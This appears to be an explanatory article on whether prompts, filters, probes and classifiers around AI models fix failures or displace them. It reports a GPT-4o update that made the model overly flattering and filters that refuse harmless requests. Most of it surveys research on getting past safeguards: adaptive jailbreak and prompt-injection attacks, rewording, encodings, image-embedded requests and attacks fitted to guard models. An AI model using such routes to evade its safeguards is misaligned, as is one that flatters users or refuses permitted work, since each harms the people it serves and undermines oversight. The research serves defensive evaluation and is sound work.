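# Do wrapper-level patches fix AI model failures or move them elsewhere?

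## What is a wrapper-level patch, and what would count as a fix?

A wrapper-level patch is a repair that a developer makes around an AI model without changing the model itself. These models are mostly large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which read text and produce text or, increasingly, actions on a computer. A model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine how it behaves. When a model does something it should not, the developer can change the weights by training it further, which is called a weight update. A wrapper-level patch leaves the weights alone and instead changes the model's standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, or the rules that send some requests elsewhere.

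In *SoK*, a survey of such filters, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call them guardrails and define them as defences that monitor and control a model without altering its weights. "Wrapper" is a slightly wider term because it also covers the standing instructions.

### One request through a deployed system

A chat app places a system prompt before the user's request. This is a block of instructions from the developer about tone, facts and forbidden subjects, and rewriting it is the quickest repair available. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company edited ChatGPT's system prompt on the same Sunday that it concluded an update had made the model too flattering. Restoring the previous weights took around 24 hours, starting on Monday. Editing the prompt doesn't change the weights, and it affects only the products that use that prompt. Anthropic sometimes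 revises the prompt in its Claude apps, but according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the revisions don't apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model.

The input classifier comes next. It is a separate, usually smaller model that judges whether the request is harmful. A developer can make it stricter or laxer by changing the threshold at which it flags a request, but teaching it a new distinction takes longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company did this for a classifier guarding Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's written rules (its "constitution", as in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers), got comments from internal and external experts, built new training data from the rules, then retrained and tested the classifier. This did not change what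 the main model could do, so a request that gets past the new classifier reaches the same model as before.

The main model then complies or refuses. Changing this step requires updating the model's weights, which takes new examples or reward signals and a training run. The model must then be tested again, because training aimed at one behaviour can shift others. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model in the flattery episode, in about a year. The filters around the model stay in place through an update, but miss rates measured with the old weights may not hold for the new ones.

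An output classifier checks the model's answer, so it can catch a harmful reply to a request that looked innocent. The developer repairs it in the same way and at the same pace as the input classifier. Wang and colleagues note that filters at this stage can add delay because they have to wait for the model's text.

The user gets the model's answer unless either classifier fires, in which case they get a refusal or a fallback, meaning a reply from a less capable model. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and visibly routes flagged requests to one of its Opus models. The routing rule is ordinary software that a developer can change without training a model. It limits who can use the stronger model's abilities but leaves those abilities unchanged. Other safeguards, such as the access controls and offline monitoring that Anthropic lists among its own, work outside this path.

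### Probes and retrained classifiers

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes a request, instead of the text. Although it reads the model's internals, a probe belongs to the wrapper because it doesn't change the model's weights. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 has a probe that runs on every request and passes whatever it flags to a second model, which judges the input and the output.

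Unlike a text filter, a probe still depends on the model's weights. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put the same set of safeguards around two openly available models and attacked both with fluent, optimised prompts. The text filters blocked the same share of prompts on both models, but a probe on the middle layer blocked none on one model and 49% on the other. A developer therefore has to re-test its probes after updating the weights.

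Developers repair a classifier by training it, which updates the classifier's own weights. This is still a wrapper-level patch because the main model has not changed. The retrained classifier still has the usual weaknesses of a trained model. It can misjudge phrasing unlike anything in its training data, and it is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a safeguard. Anthropic acknowledges this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

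### What a stack of layers is worth

An attack on this system succeeds only if every layer fails on the same attempt. The chance of that is a product:

P(harm gets through) = P(input filter misses) × P(model complies, given that miss) × P(output filter misses, given both)

In a hypothetical system, the input filter misses 20% of harmful requests, the model complies with 30% of those that reach it, and the output filter misses 20% of the resulting answers. The share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer past both filters is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012, or 1.2%. If the wording that gets past the input filter also gets past the output filter 90% of the time, the last factor rises to 0.9 and the share to 5.4%. Someone who tested the output filter alone, on all harmful requests, could still record a 20% miss rate and not notice the problem.

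Both figures are per attempt. If retries were independent, which they seldom are, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts at 1.2% each would be about 70%.

The words "given that" do most of the work in the formula. Alotaibi and Ahmed write out the dependence for two filters that see the same input. If they miss with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both miss with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

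where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Multiplying the miss rates is correct only when ρ is zero. In the invented example ρ is 0.875. A second filter still helps at that level, just far less than its own score suggests.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth." In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a rule layer of 174 text patterns and several language models acting as judges on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Of these actions, 560 should have been blocked. The rule layer missed 13.4% of them and one judge missed 10.5%. If those misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.4% of the time, and the measured rate was 1.3%. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independence would give a joint miss rate of 1.1%, but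 the measured rate was 5.2%, which means that when one judge failed, the other also failed about half the time.

Yang's data only partly support the idea that language models share blind spots that pattern-matching does not have. Some actions are hard for any judge, and this difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the overlap in blind spots, depending on the method. No one in the experiment adapted an attack to the defences. The rule layer's miss rate rose to 52.9% on an unfamiliar set of cases, even without an attacker.

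A patch can improve the score of its own layer without reducing what the whole system misses. In one of Yang's side results, adding a pack of cloud-computing rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three judges had let through.

Attackers rework their prompts for whatever defence they face, which makes it even harder to predict a stack's performance from separate tests of its layers. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked an assembled stack, more attacks got through than the separate tests implied, in every comparison precise enough to judge. The stack was also worse for ordinary users than those tests implied, refusing 83% of a set of harmless requests rather than 60%.

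### What would count as a fix

Security researchers have debated what counts as a fix for longer than AI researchers have. Maddie Stone works at Google's Project Zero, a team that studies zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) calls a patch complete only if it is both correct, so that nobody can exploit the flaw, and comprehensive, so that it covers every variant. Vendors often blocked only the path shown in the sample exploit. Six of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws already public, and for some of them attackers had to change only a line or two of code. Stone (2022) later wrote that a fix should force attackers "to start from scratch".

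The idea carries over to AI models, but the test has to be based on behaviour. An engineer can usually locate a software flaw in the code and inspect the repair, whereas nobody can normally identify the weights responsible for a bad answer. A repair fixes a given failure if the failure does not return when the request is reworded, when it arrives through another channel, or when the person asking has a different kind of access to the model. The repair must also leave harmless requests mostly unaffected, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would count as a fix.

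By this definition, no wrapper-level patch can fix a model whose weights anyone may download, because whoever runs the model can leave the wrapper off. A patch might fix a model that stays on the developer's servers, but only if it covers every product, partner and interface that leads to the model and still works on each when prompts are reworded. Weight updates must pass the same test, and changing the model is not enough to pass it.

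A failure may disappear in its original form but reappear in another, which is called displacement. The failure can move to five main places.

- A reworded request. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the results, which Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises. All five declined at first. Within two or three prompts, four of them produced lists of candidates for at least some of the voters NPR's testers were playing.

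- Another language or medium. Studies in the survey by Wang and colleagues found weaker safety behaviour in languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and other attacks hide a request in an encoding. Files and images give a request further routes past a filter that reads only what the user types.

- A task split into parts that look harmless one by one. A filter that judges single messages has nothing to object to. Some guardrails track the whole conversation for this reason, but they cannot see parts that the user takes to a different account or a different company's model.

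- Harmless users, who meet the failure as a refusal. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that many were innocent. The retrained classifier of August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Anthropic did not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research.

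- A copy of the model without the wrapper. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to selected partners, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. An API that lacks the app's system prompt is a milder case, and stolen or published weights are the extreme one.

When a model fails a test run through its API, a missing wrapper may also be the reason, but only testing both the API and the chatbot can show that. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* looks back at tests before the 2024 US election. Two companies said their election safeguards were absent because the testers had used the API instead of the chatbot. Anthropic gave a similar explanation in 2026 for errors that a separate study had found in Claude's answers on how to vote. Bot Mutiny reports that the group behind that study replied that its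 comparison of the API and the web version had shown similar results.

### Misuse, injection and plain faults

How much this matters depends on who, if anyone, is trying to get around the patch. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for an agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf, sorts the possibilities by whether the user, the website or the model is at fault.

In deliberate misuse, the user wants the forbidden result and can keep rewording the request until something works. Because the attacker picks the inputs, an average block rate over old prompts is weak evidence that a patch works. The relevant figure is the success rate of adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

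In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working, to make it act against the user. A filter on the user's own messages won't catch the attack, because those messages are harmless. The check has to cover everything the model reads, and often what it does next as well.

Some faults occur without an attacker. OpenAI ran Operator, with no mitigations, on 100 tasks it expected to be typical of users and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five of them were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that having the agent ask for confirmation before consequential steps cut the risk by about 90%. This average is informative because the errors do not adapt to the safeguard. A 90% reduction in jailbreaks would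 be much less informative, because an attacker could search for the attacks that still work and reuse them.

Some cases are hard to classify. OpenAI objected that NPR's election test "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response", which would make it misuse. But a voter who asks again because the first answer didn't help is not attacking anything, and NPR's evidence suggests that voter could well have received a list.

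## How well do prompts, filters and retrained models hold up when they are tested hard?

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks tailored to each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. All twelve failed, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The fourteen researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and several other organisations. Two had worked on defences that the team broke. Sander Schulhoff had written a guide to prompt sandwiching, and Chawin Sitawarin had co-authored StruQ.

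### Twelve defences of four kinds

Three of the twelve defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model tell trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model focused on the request. RPO adds text that an optimisation algorithm has tuned to suppress harmful answers.

Four of the defenses are filters. Three of them, Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard, are small classifiers trained on both harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, does the same job, but its workings are proprietary.

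Two defenses depend on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel tells a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action both times, such as sending the same email, the instruction probably came from the material it read, and MELON raises an alarm.

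These nine are wrapper-level patches. The other three change the model's weights by training on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers defends against jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign defend against prompt injections.

Each attack was a loop in which the attacker proposed a prompt, sent it to the defended system, scored the result, and kept and revised the most promising attempts. In the search version, a language model revised the prompts using the system's replies and scores out of ten from a second model, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. In the reinforcement-learning version, training updated the attacking model's weights to favour whatever had worked, and the attacker also received the method section of the paper that described the defence. The team tested only RPO with a third automated version, which used the target model's gradients to choose words. Human attackers followed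 the same loop in a public contest.

| Defence | Kind | Success of fixed or weak attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | 0% | 98% |
| Protect AI detector | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
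| Data Sentinel | Secret check | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Secret check | 0% | 89% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 62% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |

Most of these figures come from the paper's main chart, which Willison (2025) describes in words in *New prompt injection papers*. For two figures, the table instead uses the paper's detailed results, which differ slightly from the chart's 99% for RPO under adaptive attack and 0% for Model Armor under fixed attack.

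For the eight defences that Nasr and colleagues tested on AgentDojo, the first column of figures gives the success rate they measured when they ran the benchmark's standard attack themselves. AgentDojo simulates office and travel tasks, with injections planted in the material the agent reads. The measured rates can differ from those in a defence's own paper. For MetaSecAlign, for example, they measured 5%, while the original paper had reported 2%.

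### What a fixed test measures

A fixed test replays prompts written before the defence existed, or at least without looking at it. The result depends heavily on the model being defended. With no defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 30% of scenarios. Spotlighting reduced that to 28%, and the adaptive attack's success rate from 100% to 99%.

The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without any of the seven wrappers in the comparison, so the maker of any of them could truthfully have advertised a 0% attack success rate. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a wrapper and in 47% to 81% with one, depending on the wrapper.

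Nasr and colleagues tested two prompting defences on AgentDojo. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting used with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. Without Spotlighting, fixed attacks on the same model succeeded 5% of the time.

Old attacks are easy to resist partly because designers build defences from the same small pool of known examples that later turns up in the tests. A good score may therefore mean only that the defence is fitted to those examples. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

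He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, explain why new attacks are so easy to find. Each kind of defence judges incoming text by some feature, such as its wording, the markers around it or its effect on a secret check, and none checks whether the agent's next action follows from what the user asked for. An attacker can therefore keep the same goal but change the feature the defence relies on. For instance, a filter trained on commands may miss one rephrased as a remark about what colleagues have agreed.

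Most of the successful prompts that Nasr and colleagues collected were similarly unremarkable. Many resembled routine office notices, so a filter that blocked them would also block a good deal of real office mail. The team noticed no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet. The attackers' advantage was feedback, and they needed little of it. In the scenarios that the search eventually broke, the median number of queries before the first success on Gemini 2.5 Pro was 13 without a defence, 14 with either prompting defence and 46, the highest median, with PIGuard.

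### The human contest

More than 500 people entered the online contest, which had $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired an ordinary task from AgentDojo with an attacker's goal, and contestants wrote text for the agent to encounter as it worked. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions, but the organisers did not tell them which model it used or whether a defence was in place. Contestants beat all 40 challenges. Their successful attacks included 265 against Spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

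The contestants achieved their perfect score as a group. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The group also had many independent starts at each scenario, while the search had only one, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have improved the search's score.

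Most individual submissions failed. Against GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting, 2.3% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 1.1% with it. Some success rates were higher with a defence than without one. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have made attacks easier. Contestants varied in skill, and because the prizes rewarded short prompts, people who had found a working attack kept resubmitting trimmed versions of it. The rates per submission are therefore a poor measure of the defences. The group result is more relevant to a public product, since one person's working prompt can spread to others.

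### Wrappers compared with training

MetaSecAlign allows the cleanest comparison between retraining and wrappers, because it is a retrained version of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and Nasr and colleagues ran both models with and without wrappers.

| System | User tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 57% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
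| With Spotlighting | 39% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| With PromptGuard | 58% | 35% | 99% | 22 |
| With PIGuard | 31% | 1% | 61% | 45 |
| MetaSecAlign (retrained) alone | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| MetaSecAlign with PIGuard | 38% | 0% | 64% | 93 |

Retraining cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, and the retrained model completed more of its users' tasks than the original. It barely helped against the adaptive attack, although the attacker needed more tries. The PIGuard filter held up better, but the agent it protected completed only 31% of its tasks. The filter stopped some attacks by blocking a lot of ordinary work, which shifted the failure onto harmless users. Putting PIGuard in front of the retrained model slowed the attacker further, but the eventual success rate was no lower than with PIGuard on the original model.

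So training was no more robust than the wrappers, but it caused users far less trouble. Attacks on the other two training defences, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, succeeded every time. All three defences had trained on attacks prepared beforehand with rules of thumb and optimisation. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training against a fixed or weak set of attacks also failed. Generating fresh attacks against the classifier throughout its training did help, but only against the kinds of attack used. Their results are therefore evidence against training on attacks prepared beforehand, and leave open how well other ways of updating weights would do.

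Changing the model also made more difference than most of the wrappers. Attacks on GPT-5 Mini with no wrapper succeeded in 75% of scenarios, a lower rate than with six of the seven wrappers tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues don't explain why GPT-5 Mini was harder to break, and they think a bigger attack budget would break it too.

### What the attackers were allowed

Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could break each defence, but did not estimate the resources an attack would need. They assumed the attacker had large amounts of computing power. The search attack on filters also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider would not normally see. The tests did not include any steps a company might take against an account that sends hundreds of slightly different attacks.

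These allowances matter less than they seem to. A median of 14 queries is few enough for an amateur to manage. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios when it had no information that MELON was in use, and in 95% when it had a full description of how MELON worked.

The two columns of success rates also differ in how many tries the attack gets. The fixed attack gets one try per scenario, while the search counts as successful if any of up to 800 tries works. Some of the gap between the columns therefore comes from the extra tries.

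The attack success rates can't be used to rank the defences either, because Nasr and colleagues kept each defence's own test. Success against StruQ means making the model print a chosen phrase, while success against Data Sentinel means making it sort spam when told to judge sentiment. They also chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence.

They tested the twelve defences one at a time and left out some of the strongest deployed filters, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They say their attacks still got through when they combined several filters, but they give no rates for the combinations. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found weaknesses in combined defences, which did worse in their experiments than separate tests of the layers implied.

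Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having, because they stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to add. Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, since a motivated attacker will look for the remaining 1%. They disagree mostly about who is attacking. A filter can be worth adding to deter casual misuse and still give no protection to an agent that handles someone's bank account.

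### Later tests

He and colleagues re-tested seven of the twelve defences in June 2026 with six adaptive attacks on much smaller models. They compared the most successful fixed attack against each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% for fixed attacks to 41.8% for adaptive ones, and on Llama 3.1 8B the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had done well against the fixed attacks, failed up to half the time against adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B. Adaptive attacks also did better in the earlier study, but the size of the gap here is hard to interpret because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had selected as vulnerable.

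The same paper proposes RETA, a trained defence meant to avoid both of the weaknesses the paper identifies. A simulated attacker is rewarded for succeeding in ways that earlier attacks did not cover, which keeps the training examples varied. The model then learns to reason, before each action, about whether the action serves the user's request. None of the six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time, and the average success rates on the two models were 2.9% and 3.8%. RETA was tested by its own designers, as the earlier defences were. But the attacks were adaptive, so the result deserves more weight than another near-zero score on a fixed list of attacks.

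One wrapper has withstood an adaptive test. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) planted secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them over hundreds of rounds. They tested nine arrangements of defences across more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary application code, which inspected each answer before the user received it, leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks.

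The task suited that check unusually well because the developer knows exactly what the secret is, and a program can search the output for it. This is one of the few cases where a wrapper looks like a fix. Nobody can list in advance every passage that would help someone make a weapon, so a filter for those passages has to assess meaning.

Other defences restrict what an agent may do, whatever text it has read. CaMeL, for example, has the agent plan its actions before it sees any untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues did not test such designs because the attacks they were using would inevitably have failed in most of the chosen scenarios, where the plan doesn't depend on that material. They add that the designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for attacking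 these defences properly. According to the paper, whether they would hold up or fail as the earlier ones did was not "known today".

By late 2026 the models themselves had become much more resistant to prompt injection. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind technical report, describes fixed attacks as exhausted since mid-2025. Attacks reused from a public contest for human red-teamers work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But these attacks are also a fixed list, and the researchers suspected that a better attacker would succeed more often.

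A swarm of AI agents attacked several openly available models and four versions of Gemini, with Google's protections outside the model switched off. The agents worked in teams, posted notes to a shared board and looked at one another's best attempts. Their goal was to make the model take an action unrelated to the user's task, usually a harmless one. This tested whether the model could ignore planted instructions, not merely whether it recognised danger. The swarm succeeded even against the most robust models. All of the targets became easier to break when more capable models ran the swarm, so a model's score against one year's attackers may not hold against the next year's.

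### Who does the refusing?

An attack can fail because the filter blocked it or because the model refused it. Published safety scores usually add the two together, so any filter will look effective in front of a model that already resists most attacks. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts blocks and refusals separately.

The count is simple because the same request cannot produce both outcomes. When the guardrail blocks a request, the system returns a fixed sentence and the model never receives the request. The researchers counted exact copies of that sentence as blocks. Another model judged which of the remaining answers were refusals. The guardrail's share is then

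share = guardrail blocks ÷ (guardrail blocks + model refusals)

The paper tested WildGuard, an openly available text classifier, in front of two small models that accept both images and text, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test used 100 harmful requests. The three numbers in the paper's title come from varying what WildGuard was given to read.

- The attacker puts the request in an image. WildGuard receives only a harmless line of text and blocks nothing. The model produces every refusal, and the guardrail's share is 0%.

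- The attacker disguises the request with an encoding, and WildGuard reads the disguised text, as it would in a real product. It blocks 28 to 30 requests, and the model refuses another 34 to 44. The share is 41% to 45%.

- The model receives the disguised request, but the tester gives WildGuard the plain request behind it. WildGuard now blocks 98 and the model refuses about one, for a share of 99%. Attack success falls to 1%, from between 25% and 48% when WildGuard reads the disguised text.

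The last arrangement can't occur in a real product, because the attacker never sends the plain version. It can easily occur in a test, since benchmarks often store both versions and some testing code has a single field for the prompt, with no way to record which version it holds. Zhang and colleagues found one case in which this had inflated a result. ECSO, a defence that re-checks and rewrites a model's answers, appeared to reduce attack success on one model by 63 percentage points. When ECSO was given only what the attacker had sent, the reduction was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the error is widespread.

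Zhang and colleagues also sent 100 undisguised harmful requests, first as text and then as pictures of that text. Two text-only classifiers, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, blocked 100 and 81 of the text requests but none of the pictures. GuardReasoner-VL, which also reads images, blocked 99 in each form. The text-only guards let every harmless picture through as well, because the pictures never reached them. A developer can close this gap by using a guard that reads images, though the researchers warn that wider coverage also blocks more harmless requests.

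The researchers stress that the share only divides up the refusals a system produces and does not measure the harm it prevents. For example, one target model, Qwen3-VL-8B, refused most of the requests on its own. Image attacks succeeded 6% of the time with no guard and 4% with either text-only guard, so the guards' failure to block anything did little damage. Pixtral-12B was much more willing to answer, and the same attacks succeeded 60% of the time with no guard, 59% and 61% with the text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that reads images.

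The share of requests a guardrail blocks can also overstate its value. When WildGuard screened the disguised requests, it blocked 28 to 30 out of 100, but attack success fell by only 9 to 20 percentage points compared with no guard. The model would not have given a harmful answer to many of the blocked requests anyway. To judge what a guardrail adds, a buyer needs to know both the share it blocks and how much it lowers attack success compared with the model alone.

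SemanticSmooth, one of the wrappers in the study, rewords the prompt several times and takes a majority vote among the answers, so it doesn't have to recognise a harmful request. On InternVL3-8B it worked well against requests disguised as computer code, cutting their success rate from 57% to 2%, but for requests disguised as formal logic the rate fell only from 39% to 30%. None of the attacks in the study adapted to the defence they faced, so both results are optimistic.

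### Guard models facing an attack fitted to them

An adaptive attacker can succeed even through a channel that the guard can read. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) tailored an attack to each of four guard models and to their own filter, LADE. LADE looks at the probabilities that the protected model assigns to possible first words of its reply, and blocks a request if the pattern resembles the ones that known harmful requests produce. Like a probe, this wrapper takes its signal from the model it protects.

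The researchers started from GCG, an established algorithm that adds a short string to a harmful request and keeps adjusting it until the model begins to comply. For the fitted version, they gave the algorithm a second goal of making the guard being tested rate the request as harmless. They tested every guard on the same 50 harmful prompts with the same computing budget, using Llama 3 8B as the protected model.

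| Guard | Harmful prompts caught, ordinary GCG | Harmful prompts caught, fitted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 61% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 92% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

Llama Guard 3 tied for first place under the ordinary attack but caught only one prompt in fifty under the fitted one. WildGuard, which scored almost the same under the ordinary attack, caught eleven in fifty under the fitted one. The ordinary test made the guards look better than they were and hid large differences between them.

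Lee and colleagues think LADE did better because its signal is harder to separate from the attack's purpose. A stand-alone guard is a different model, so an attacker can treat evading it and getting the main model to comply as two nearly independent problems. With LADE, the attacker has to change the main model's first reaction while still getting it to comply. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one attack, run by LADE's designers, who say LADE is not fully robust. It caught the attack 42% of the time on average across four protected models.

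The attacker also had full access to the weights of both the guard and the model. Anyone can get the weights of these guards, which are free to download, but not those of a filter that a company keeps on its own servers. The table also counts only what the guards caught, so the model may still have refused some of the prompts that got past them.

LADE can take in new examples without retraining, so its designers also tried patching it. They collected prompts from AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak generator, that had slipped past LADE and added them to its list of known harmful patterns. On AutoDAN prompts left off that list, LADE's catch rate rose from 42% to 93.5%, while the share of harmless requests it blocked rose from 2.2% to 5.4%. When they then tailored the attack to the patched version, LADE's catch rate fell from 96% to 48%. Without the patch, LADE caught 24% in the same test.

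## How strong are the best deployed classifiers?

The study of twelve defences did not test Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are among the most heavily tested filters on any public AI product. They block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers have found universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across the whole forbidden subject, for several versions. But finding them took tens of hours of skilled work or a purpose-built automated attack, whereas the automated search in the twelve-defence study typically needed a few dozen queries.

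### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds the filters. Staff first write a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary English for what kinds of content to block, such as help with buying restricted chemicals, and what kinds to allow, such as high-school chemistry. The list of allowed content is essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

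A language model not trained to refuse then writes requests that cover every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic multiplies these examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and contractors supply harmless requests. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the rules and repeat the process without waiting for examples from real attackers.

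Anthropic trains two language models on this material, one to classify inputs and one to classify outputs. The input classifier learns to block harmful requests and also prompts that set up a private code, because the output classifier receives only the answer and could not decode it.

The output classifier works while the model is still writing. After each token, a word or piece of a word, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold. Users therefore don't have to wait for a check on the finished text. The system also can't take back a decision to stop, so what matters is the highest estimate so far, not the latest one. The training gradually shifts from one to the other:

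pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)

Here sₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens, pₜ is the prediction that training compares with the correct label, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because the classifier then learns from only one token in each answer.

### Two systems in one paper

The January 2025 paper reports on two systems: a prototype that people attacked for two months, and a later version that used little enough compute and refused few enough requests to be practical. Because the results come from different systems, combining them would give too favorable a picture.

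The prototype covered all four kinds of weapon. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part, and they had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Another model judged this using a list of expected points. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why Anthropic usually says "over 3,000".

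None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Many of the best reports exploited the grading. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others gave answers that matched the expected points through length alone. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier flagged the response.

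The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too many for a usable product. For the later version, Anthropic trained smaller classifiers, expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and narrowed the subject to chemical weapons. Anthropic's announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, too little to distinguish from chance, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. According to Sharma and colleagues, the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

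So the deployable system had been tested only on prompts written in advance, while the one people had attacked could not be deployed. The prompts were a harder test than most fixed lists, because some were designed to get past classifiers and many used techniques that Anthropic had kept out of the training data. But the test still did not include attackers who could adapt their prompts to the defence.

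Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the human test of the prototype. These prompts succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and about 14% against the ordinary, safety-trained model. Adding an input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. The classifiers lowered the success rate far more than safety training did on these prompts, though the prompts came from people who were trying to beat the classifiers. Many had softened their questions to do so, which probably explains why even the model with no safety training gave so few answers that counted as harmful.

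### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. Contestants had to get detailed answers to eight questions. The 339 people who got past the first question sent more than 300,000 messages and spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours.

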